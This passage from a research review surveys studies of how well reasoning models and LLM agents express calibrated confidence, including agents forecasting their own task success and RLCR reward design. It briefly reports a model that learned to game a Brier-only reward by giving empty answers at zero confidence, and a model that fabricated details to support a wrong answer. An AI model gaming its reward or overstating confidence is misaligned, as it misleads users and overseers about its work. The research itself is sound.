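Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open-weight reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two factual and four with difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model worked through each question, assessed its own reasoning, and then picked one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

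Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The count should probably be 32, which is still a strong result, because their full results contain another exception. On one set of mathematics questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE (0.105) than the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.094).

The factual questions provide the fairest test because reasoning hardly affects accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill was right 72.7% of the time and Qwen2.5 71.8%, so higher accuracy cannot explain why R1-Distill's ECE was only a third as large (0.042 against 0.129). Qwen2.5 gave one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the questions, while R1-Distill used a wider range.

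The size of the improvement depends on how the models express their confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test, prompting the models for a plain number. The table includes NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions.

| Questions and format | ECE, Qwen2.5 | ECE, R1-Distill | AUROC, Qwen2.5 | AUROC, R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ten levels | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
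| TriviaQA, plain number | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| NonambigQA, ten levels | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA, plain number | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |

When models stated their confidence as plain numbers, R1-Distill's advantage in ECE almost vanished, but its AUROC advantage grew. The other model families showed a similar pattern. Three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher ECE than their chat counterparts on NonambigQA, although two of the differences were tiny. All four had a higher AUROC on both question sets. In this format, reasoning mainly helped the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but a developer would still have to rescale the numbers.

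Reasoning and chat models are also trained differently, which could explain some of these differences. Qwen3-32B avoids this problem because the same weights can answer with reasoning on or off. When the model expressed its confidence in phrases alone, turning reasoning on lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. The reasoning itself therefore seems to cause much of the improvement. These results fit the finding by Michael and colleagues that reasoning models adjust their confidence to difficulty better than chat models.

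### What the chain contributes

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain off at eleven points, from beginning to end, and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning models' calibration and ranking usually improved steadily as they used more of the chain. The chat models showed no consistent trend, and their calibration sometimes got worse.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 remove parts of R1-Distill's reasoning chains, and R1-Distill stated an answer and a confidence based on each edited chain.

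| Chain | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

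Removing alternatives and backtracking left only the text that supported the final answer, and ECE rose to about the same level as with no chain. Accuracy barely changed, so the model was more confident in answers of the same quality. In the published example, this edit also removed every expression of doubt and made the chain much shorter. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of considering alternatives, but it shows that one-sided reasoning makes this model overconfident.

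Removing phrases of doubt worsened ECE but improved AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, and its answers at 95% were generally right. Explicitly assessing its confidence made little difference, so most of the useful information seems to come from the model's reasoning about the question itself.

Chat models' confidence also became more accurate when the prompt contained three examples of R1-Distill's exploratory chains. GLM-4-32B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their chains brought no reliable further improvement. A chain's content appears to matter more than its length.

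### Finding every solution

Considering alternatives should be especially useful when a task has several right answers and the model has to find them all. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to list every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. They compared each model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of the valid solutions it found. A model that finds three of ten solutions and states 90% confidence is overconfident by 60 percentage points.

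On the timetables, models that wrote short chains had an ECE above 0.78 in all three families. Long chains reduced it by at least 0.18 and brought it below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The open-weight models remained badly overconfident even with long chains. Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the timetables and had an ECE of 0.77.

Models with long reasoning chains found more solutions and stated lower confidence, and both changes reduced ECE. Guan and colleagues also interrupted long chains after different numbers of reflection steps and found that more reflection raised recall and lowered confidence. This suggests that reasoning made the models more cautious, and it is better evidence than a comparison of separate models would be.

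These ECEs are not comparable with those for single answers, because they measure confidence against recall. A list with nine of ten solutions has a recall of 0.9 but is incomplete. If a model interpreted "confidence" as the probability that the list is complete, the correct response would be 0%, but this measure would treat the model as underconfident by 90 percentage points.

### Larger reasoning budgets

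Some companies let developers choose how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared low, medium and high settings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on five question sets. Averaged over all the questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract, which states that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

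The improvement was clearest on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and ECE fell by 5.5. Neither changed much on StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps. More reasoning hurt calibration on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once. Accuracy rose only slightly there, while ECE rose by more.

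Mei and colleagues also examined the questions that a model answered wrongly at every setting. Going from low to high reasoning raised ECE on these questions by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. These increases are less serious than they sound, because when every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin and ECE equals the average confidence. Any rise in confidence therefore raises ECE. On questions that a model always answers correctly, the same rise in confidence would lower ECE.

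Suppose a model gets the same 80 of 100 questions right however long it reasons. More reasoning raises its confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 on those questions and from 0.60 to 0.65 on the other 20. On the wrong answers alone, ECE rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Over all 100 questions, it falls from 0.36 to 0.21, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers grows. The increases for o3-mini and Claude show that extra reasoning can raise confidence in a wrong answer, but they are weak evidence about overall calibration.

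### Facts the model does not know

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how much 14 models reasoned on three sets of factual questions, without letting them search for information. They prompted most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". None of the models stated a confidence.

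More reasoning often increased the number of wrong answers and rarely increased the number of right ones. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. Two models improved, but mostly by declining more questions. Of the wrong answers Grok-3 mini stopped giving, 93% became "I don't know" and the rest became correct.

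These results suggest a problem with confidence, although the number of wrong answers, like Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate", doesn't measure calibration. gpt-oss-20b was told to answer only when sure, so giving an answer implies high confidence, but most of its additional answers were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reasoning cannot help a model recall a fact that it never learned. Everything the model writes comes from the question and its weights, so a longer chain cannot contain more information about the right answer than they do. If the answer is equally likely to be any of m possibilities, a standard inequality gives

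P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m,

where I is the information about the answer that training left in the model. For a birthday the model knows nothing about, I = 0 and m = 365, so it must be wrong at least 88% of the time. (The actual figure for a random guess is 99.7%, so the bound is loose.) The argument limits accuracy, not calibration. The model could still state a confidence of 1/365, and nothing in the theorem explains why it would become more confident.

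Access to a search tool removes this limit. GPT-5 mini answered questions that required finding obscure documents, with and without search. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens with no gain in accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

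Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested how well a model estimates experts' confidence, rather than how well it judges its own answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked whether the scientists had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. With no reasoning, the model's average rating was 6% too high. With 384 tokens of reasoning, it was 21.3% too high. On a similar task about experts' certainty that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the error grew from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

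This tests whether a model can identify how confident experts are in a statement, not how confident the model is in its own answer. A model could answer that scientists have very high confidence in a statement and give that answer only a 30% chance of being right. The results show that reasoning can push judgements about evidence in one direction, at least in this model. But accuracy on the climate statements did not fall steadily with more reasoning. It rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

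Search raised accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC reports print the confidence level directly after each statement, so the model may simply have looked up the answers.

### Confidence before and after solving

A more direct test is to ask the same model for its confidence before it solves a problem and again afterwards. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles. Both confidence ratings refer to the same answer, so accuracy is identical and any change in ECE comes from confidence alone.

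| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

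Solving the problem usually made confidence more accurate. ECE fell in three of the six cases and barely changed on trivia. AUROC rose in five, although some of those increases were within the margin of error. The largest gain was Claude's on mathematics, where its earlier confidence had ranked its answers no better than chance.

Claude's calibration got worse on logic puzzles, and the rise in ECE from 0.341 to 0.472 is too large to be chance. Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning can create false certainty. Another possible explanation is that every response was limited to 450 tokens. That is very little for a difficult logic puzzle, and some solutions may have ended before the model could check them. The result is a reason to test confidence on each kind of task, but it isn't evidence about long chains of reasoning.

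### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the effect of reasoning on accuracy is separated from its effect on confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level,

ECE = average confidence − accuracy.

When a model is overconfident, more reasoning lowers ECE only if it raises accuracy more than confidence. On GPQA, Mei and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and ECE fell by 5.5, which implies that average confidence rose by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved, so even a modest rise in confidence made calibration worse.

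Mei and colleagues also found a nearly perfect negative correlation between accuracy and ECE across question sets for three of the four models in their main comparison, as the hard-easy effect predicts.

The findings on factual questions still conflict. Where accuracy was nearly constant, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning made confidence more accurate, but extra reasoning on SimpleQA made it less accurate. This may be because Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while the SimpleQA results compare long chains with shorter ones. Considering the alternatives once may reveal most of the doubt that a model can detect, and further reasoning may then only add arguments for the answer it has already chosen. "Wait" did not improve calibration, which supports this explanation.

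Question difficulty could also explain the conflict. The models in Yoon and colleagues' study answered about 70% to 80% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, while those in Mei and colleagues' study answered fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary one model's reasoning budget from zero to very large on both easy and hard factual questions.

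Measuring AUROC, which studies of larger reasoning budgets generally leave out, would also help. Rescaling with a separate function for each budget could correct a general rise in confidence, but not one that mainly affects wrong answers.

### Early commitment

The usual explanation for the harm is that a model commits to an answer early and then generates text that supports it. Each new token depends on the text so far, so once a chain contains a possible answer, the model is more likely to generate text that fits it. The model then states its confidence based on a chain that contains a long argument for one answer and little against it.

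Zhao and colleagues give an example in which gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour from an AI association. With less reasoning, the model declined to answer. When it reasoned for longer, it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and eventually wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong.

They also measured where in each chain the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort but only 17.2% at high effort, which they interpret as a sign of early commitment. But these positions are relative to chain length, and the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long on average. If that ratio also holds for chains that end in wrong answers, the wrong answer first appeared about three times as many tokens into the high-effort chains. The model may have committed no sooner and just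 kept writing for longer afterwards. The wrong answer also recurred more often in the longer chains, which fits their explanation better, although longer text offers more chances for repetition.

The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues is the best evidence for the last part of the explanation. They changed the chain but kept the model and questions the same, and R1-Distill became overconfident when given only the text that supported its answer. This doesn't show that unedited chains become one-sided as they grow. R1-Distill's own chains generally did not, since its calibration improved as they got longer.

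Kale's analysis of 200 wrong answers suggests the opposite. When a model had made up facts, its average confidence was 0.837 before solving the problem and 0.758 afterwards. The model was overconfident from the start, and writing the solution slightly reduced its overconfidence. However, responses were limited to 450 tokens, which left the model little room to build up support for a false answer.

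Guan and colleagues looked for early commitment inside Qwen3-8B by measuring attention entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its attention over more tokens. In the middle layers, entropy was higher with long chains than with short ones, as they expected if short chains made the model settle too soon. But wider attention is only an indirect sign of considering other answers, and long chains contain more text to attend to, which could itself raise entropy. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe early commitment mathematically, but they used only 47 questions and reported the lowest calibration error with the most reasoning.

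Early commitment is therefore plausible and probably explains some errors, but its overall importance is unknown. A direct test would insert a wrong answer near the start of some reasoning chains, let the model continue for different lengths, and measure how its confidence in that answer changes.

### Asking a model to criticize its own chain

If a model becomes overconfident by building a case for its answer, asking it to look for flaws might help. To test this, Mei and colleagues gave a model its earlier reasoning and answer in a new conversation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model could change its confidence but not its answer. In the neutral version, they asked it to think about the reasoning, and in a more critical version, they asked it to identify flaws. In the most critical version, they also hid the confidence it had originally stated.

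In one example, the model had to say when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, guessing from Serra's age. After looking for flaws, it lowered its confidence to 20%. The correct year was 1969.

On average across three models and three difficult question sets, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse and both critical prompts improved it. The largest improvement was on SimpleQA, for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that o3-mini and Claude both got wrong, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75% when asked for flaws, while Claude found none and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

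The critical prompts may work mainly by lowering models' confidence in all their answers. Almost any reasoning looks weaker to a reader who has to find fault with it, and lowering confidence overall improves ECE when a model is overconfident. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the most critical prompt made ECE slightly worse. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether criticism helped the models recognize their wrong answers. If criticism only lowers confidence overall, rescaling would do the same without a second response.

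## How well agents predict their own success on long tasks

A chain of thought contains only text that the model wrote, while an agent's history also contains search results, error messages and replies from users. The agent's actions also change its environment, sometimes permanently. An agent that books flights can ask for the traveller's dates before it pays, but may be unable to undo the payment. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty can fall during a task, because a question or a database query may settle what the agent did not know. Most existing methods only carry uncertainty forward from one step to the next. On simulated customer service tasks, averages of token probabilities and of stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.69.

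A user deciding whether to let an agent continue needs a forecast of

P(success | history so far).

The probability that an agent will complete its task can differ greatly from the probability that its latest step is right. An agent whose search has just failed may still have a 0.8 chance of success if it has time to try another, while an agent that has just run a correct command may have a 0.05 chance if it has almost run out of steps.

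A calibrated forecast equals the average of the forecasts that could follow it after the next step. It can rise or fall during a single attempt, but at every stage its average over many attempts should equal the success rate.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of agents' success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. It could read files but not run the tests.

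Before the work, this agent saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards it saw the proposed code change, or patch, and judged whether the patch was correct. In another version of the review, it had instructions to look for bugs first.

| Model and success rate | Forecast | Average forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
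| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

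All the forecasts were much too high. Forecasting each model's actual success rate on every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17, which are better than any in the table, but nobody would know those rates in advance.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked outcomes better than ordinary reviews made after it. The differences were small, and none was statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 for the forecasts and 0.42 to 0.67 for the reviews. If the two were equally good, the forecasts would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight.

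Looking for bugs gave the lowest ECE in the table for every model, but cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary review. For GPT, it lowered estimates almost equally on successful attempts (by 0.11) and failed ones (by 0.12). Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews worked better, reducing their ECE to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 0.08 on successes and 0.16 on failures, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18. The search for bugs may have found real flaws for Claude and Gemini, but these differences were not significant either.

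Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps in each attempt. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. The declines were similar whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so they gave little warning of failure, but they did improve ECE. At the halfway point, Claude's ECE was 0.19, lower than when it looked for bugs, but its AUROC was only 0.52.

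### Why seeing the work may not help

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts agents from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. In another case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. An agent looking for bugs gave it 25% because another part of the program would still drop the new data. This patch also failed.

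A reviewer built on the same model may also share the misunderstanding that produced the mistake. Favouritism is a weaker explanation, since on 25 tasks GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself to forecast its success after every tool call. They tested ten models on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only four models' forecasts separated successes from failures (measured by AUROC) significantly better at the end than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would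 solve, then slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose early and later fell below its starting value. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell during the work, perhaps because they prompted a separate agent to look for signs of confusion.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects earnings by offering models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' decisions made sense given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly by declining more contracts and only slightly by choosing better ones.

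On other tasks, the confidence an agent states at the end can be very informative. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on difficult questions that they could research online. Stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, none of the signals tested exceeded 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, 87% of attempts contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5. Early confidence often concerned a lead that the agent later dropped.

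On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents changed direction less often, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. These agents had seen the output of their commands, unlike Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who could not run the tests. An agent researching a question can similarly check a candidate answer against each clue. Access to this kind of evidence probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

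The confidence was poorly calibrated despite its good ranking. On the research questions, ECE was 0.46 halfway through and still 0.34 at the end. Li and colleagues nevertheless made use of the final confidence by restarting the task when it was low and telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, this produced more correct answers than the method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), in which an agent stops to reflect whenever its confidence drops during the work.

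### Task difficulty and step count

An agent's forecasts can have a high AUROC even if they contain no information about how the current attempt is going. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds in eight, then makes ten at a hard task and succeeds in two. It states a confidence of 0.8 on every easy attempt and 0.2 on every hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.80. Within each task, however, every attempt has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

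Step count can have an even larger effect when researchers treat every step as a separate forecast. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps, failed ones take 50, and confidence depends only on the step number, falling with each step. Steps from successful attempts are all early, so they tend to have higher confidence. The AUROC over all steps is 0.90, even though a successful attempt and a failed one have the same confidence at step 5.

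Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these effects. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to state with every action the probability that the attempt would succeed. He based the reward for each forecast on its Brier score, calculated from whether the attempt succeeded.

Hathidara first trained and tested the model on recorded attempts. The AUROC of its confidence over all steps rose from near chance to 0.681 on ALFWorld's household tasks, 0.722 on TextWorld's text adventures and 0.850 on WebShop's simulated shopping. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 on the same three benchmarks. After he removed what those two variables could predict, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. However, he could not remove the effect of task difficulty because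 he had only one recorded attempt per task.

He then had the agent make several new attempts at each of a set of ALFWorld tasks, trained it on those attempts, and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The table compares the untrained agent with four versions trained with slightly different rewards.

| What AUROC compares | Steps included | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | First three | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
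| Tasks, using average confidence in each | First three | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | All | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Across all attempts, the improvement was statistically reliable for every version. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, he found no reliable improvement, whether or not he also matched the step. These comparisons are imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so they do not rule out a modest gain.

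Training mainly helped the agent recognize difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Of the most confident tenth of forecasts in the first three steps, between 56% and 66% came from successful attempts, up from 49%. These forecasts could help a developer decide which tasks to give to a person, but not whether to abandon one attempt and start another.

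The fall in ECE, from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, is less impressive because most of it could come from learning that success was rare. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts were much longer, so only about 6% of steps belonged to successes. A constant forecast of 0.06 would therefore have had an ECE of almost zero. Average confidence moved towards that rate, falling from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

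On TextWorld, training improved the ranking of attempts at the same task by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three. But after training, AUROC over those three steps was only about 0.51. A control that rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format did about as well, so the gain may not come from the calibration reward.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

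An agent can be certain of its next action merely because of an arbitrary choice it made earlier. Suppose it has to find a log file and opens folder A or folder B with equal probability. In folder A it always reads the first file, and in folder B it always reads the second. Once it has chosen a folder, its next decision is certain, but over many attempts it reads the first file in A about half the time and the second file in B the other half.

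Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, express this as

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x),

where x is the task, yₜ is the decision at step t, H is entropy and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the current decision, and the second is the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is log 2, or 0.69.

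UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty from ten sampled attempts, because computing it exactly would require following every possible sequence of decisions. At each step it draws ten candidate decisions, follows one at random and measures how much the wording of the others differs from it. Larger differences increase the uncertainty passed to later steps. UProp then adds up both kinds of uncertainty, adjusts for the number of steps and averages over the attempts.

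UProp does not follow the other candidates, so it cannot measure whether they would have led to different later decisions. Two commands with the same effect but different wording still add inherited uncertainty. Duan and colleagues report that inherited uncertainty makes up most of the total after the first few steps. This is partly because UProp adds up contributions from all earlier decisions.

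The UProp paper tested five models on tasks in a Linux operating system (AgentBench-OS) and on StrategyQA's multi-step questions with access to Wikipedia. UProp's average AUROC on the Linux tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, the entropy of each decision averaged over steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. UProp beat every alternative in eight of the ten combinations of model and test.

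Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, more than UProp's average advantage over ordinary entropy. These results concern only ranking, since Duan and colleagues did not measure calibration. The method also needs ten attempts, so it works only for tasks that an agent can safely repeat, which excludes many with irreversible actions.

### Predicting success from hidden states

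A classifier that reads a model's internal activations needs only one attempt at a task to estimate the agent's chance of success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two such methods on three small coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents had up to ten turns to complete tasks in Bash (a command language), SQL (a database language) or Python.

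Latent Trajectory Dynamics measures how the model's hidden state changes between points such as the end of its reasoning, its action and the feedback that follows. It summarizes these changes in 28 numbers, from which a logistic regression predicts success. The Action Representation Probe takes the last-layer hidden state at the end of each action, averages these states over the attempt and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression predicts success from these numbers, and Platt scaling adjusts the prediction.

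Mammen and colleagues compared both with the average token probability, also rescaled, and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration. This method, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), uses 48 features of the token probabilities over the whole attempt. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Method | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.528 |
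| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.672 | 0.756 | 0.661 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.706 | 0.727 | 0.658 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.738 |

The Action Representation Probe ranked attempts better than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine model-task combinations. Latent Trajectory Dynamics did no better than Holistic Trajectory Calibration on average, so most of the gain came from the hidden states at each action rather than from how the states changed.

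The probe's ECE was between 0.024 and 0.070. Average token probability sometimes had a lower ECE, including 0.002 for DeepSeek-Coder on Python. In that case, however, its AUROC was only 0.520, and its Brier score was 0.230, worse than the probe's 0.179.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so the probe may mainly detect difficult tasks, as Hathidara's trained agent did. The probe also averaged hidden states over completed attempts, so the results do not show how early it could predict failure. Reading the hidden states during an attempt would add almost no computation, but a developer would need access to the model's activations and labelled attempts to train the probe.

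## Training models to report calibrated confidence

A developer can train a model to state more accurate confidence itself, rather than estimate its confidence from outside with a rescaling function or probe. This is usually done by changing the reward in reinforcement learning, and it requires training questions whose answers a program can check. After training, the model states its confidence with every response, so a user doesn't need access to its logits or activations. The training greatly improves calibration on questions like those used in training, but the improvement is usually smaller on unfamiliar questions. A model with low calibration error may also still discriminate poorly between its correct and incorrect answers.

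### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a response 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a right answer earns 1 point whether the model claims 10% or 100% confidence. Guessing also scores better than declining to answer, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

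*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, with this reward on a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs with each question. The trained model answered 63.0% of questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as if it had claimed certainty about every answer.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

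reward = y − (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.3, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.09.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence c equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is still higher for better answers. For example, it is 0.36 when p = 0.6 and 0.09 when p = 0.3.

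With only the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, a calibrated model whose answer has probability p of being correct would earn −p(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

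RLCR gives correctness just enough weight to prevent this. If a right answer earned w points, a calibrated model would earn wp − p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right. With any w below 1, this average falls as p rises from zero, so a surely wrong answer would earn more than one with a small chance of being right. At w = 1, the weight RLCR uses, the average never falls, but it rises very slowly at first. Raising an answer's chance of being right from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 points, compared with 0.1 under the usual reward. This could slow learning on very hard problems, although RLCR caused little loss of accuracy in the experiments.

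### Why a log score can fail

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't combine safely with a reward for correctness. If the model reports p honestly, its average reward is

p + p log(p) + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

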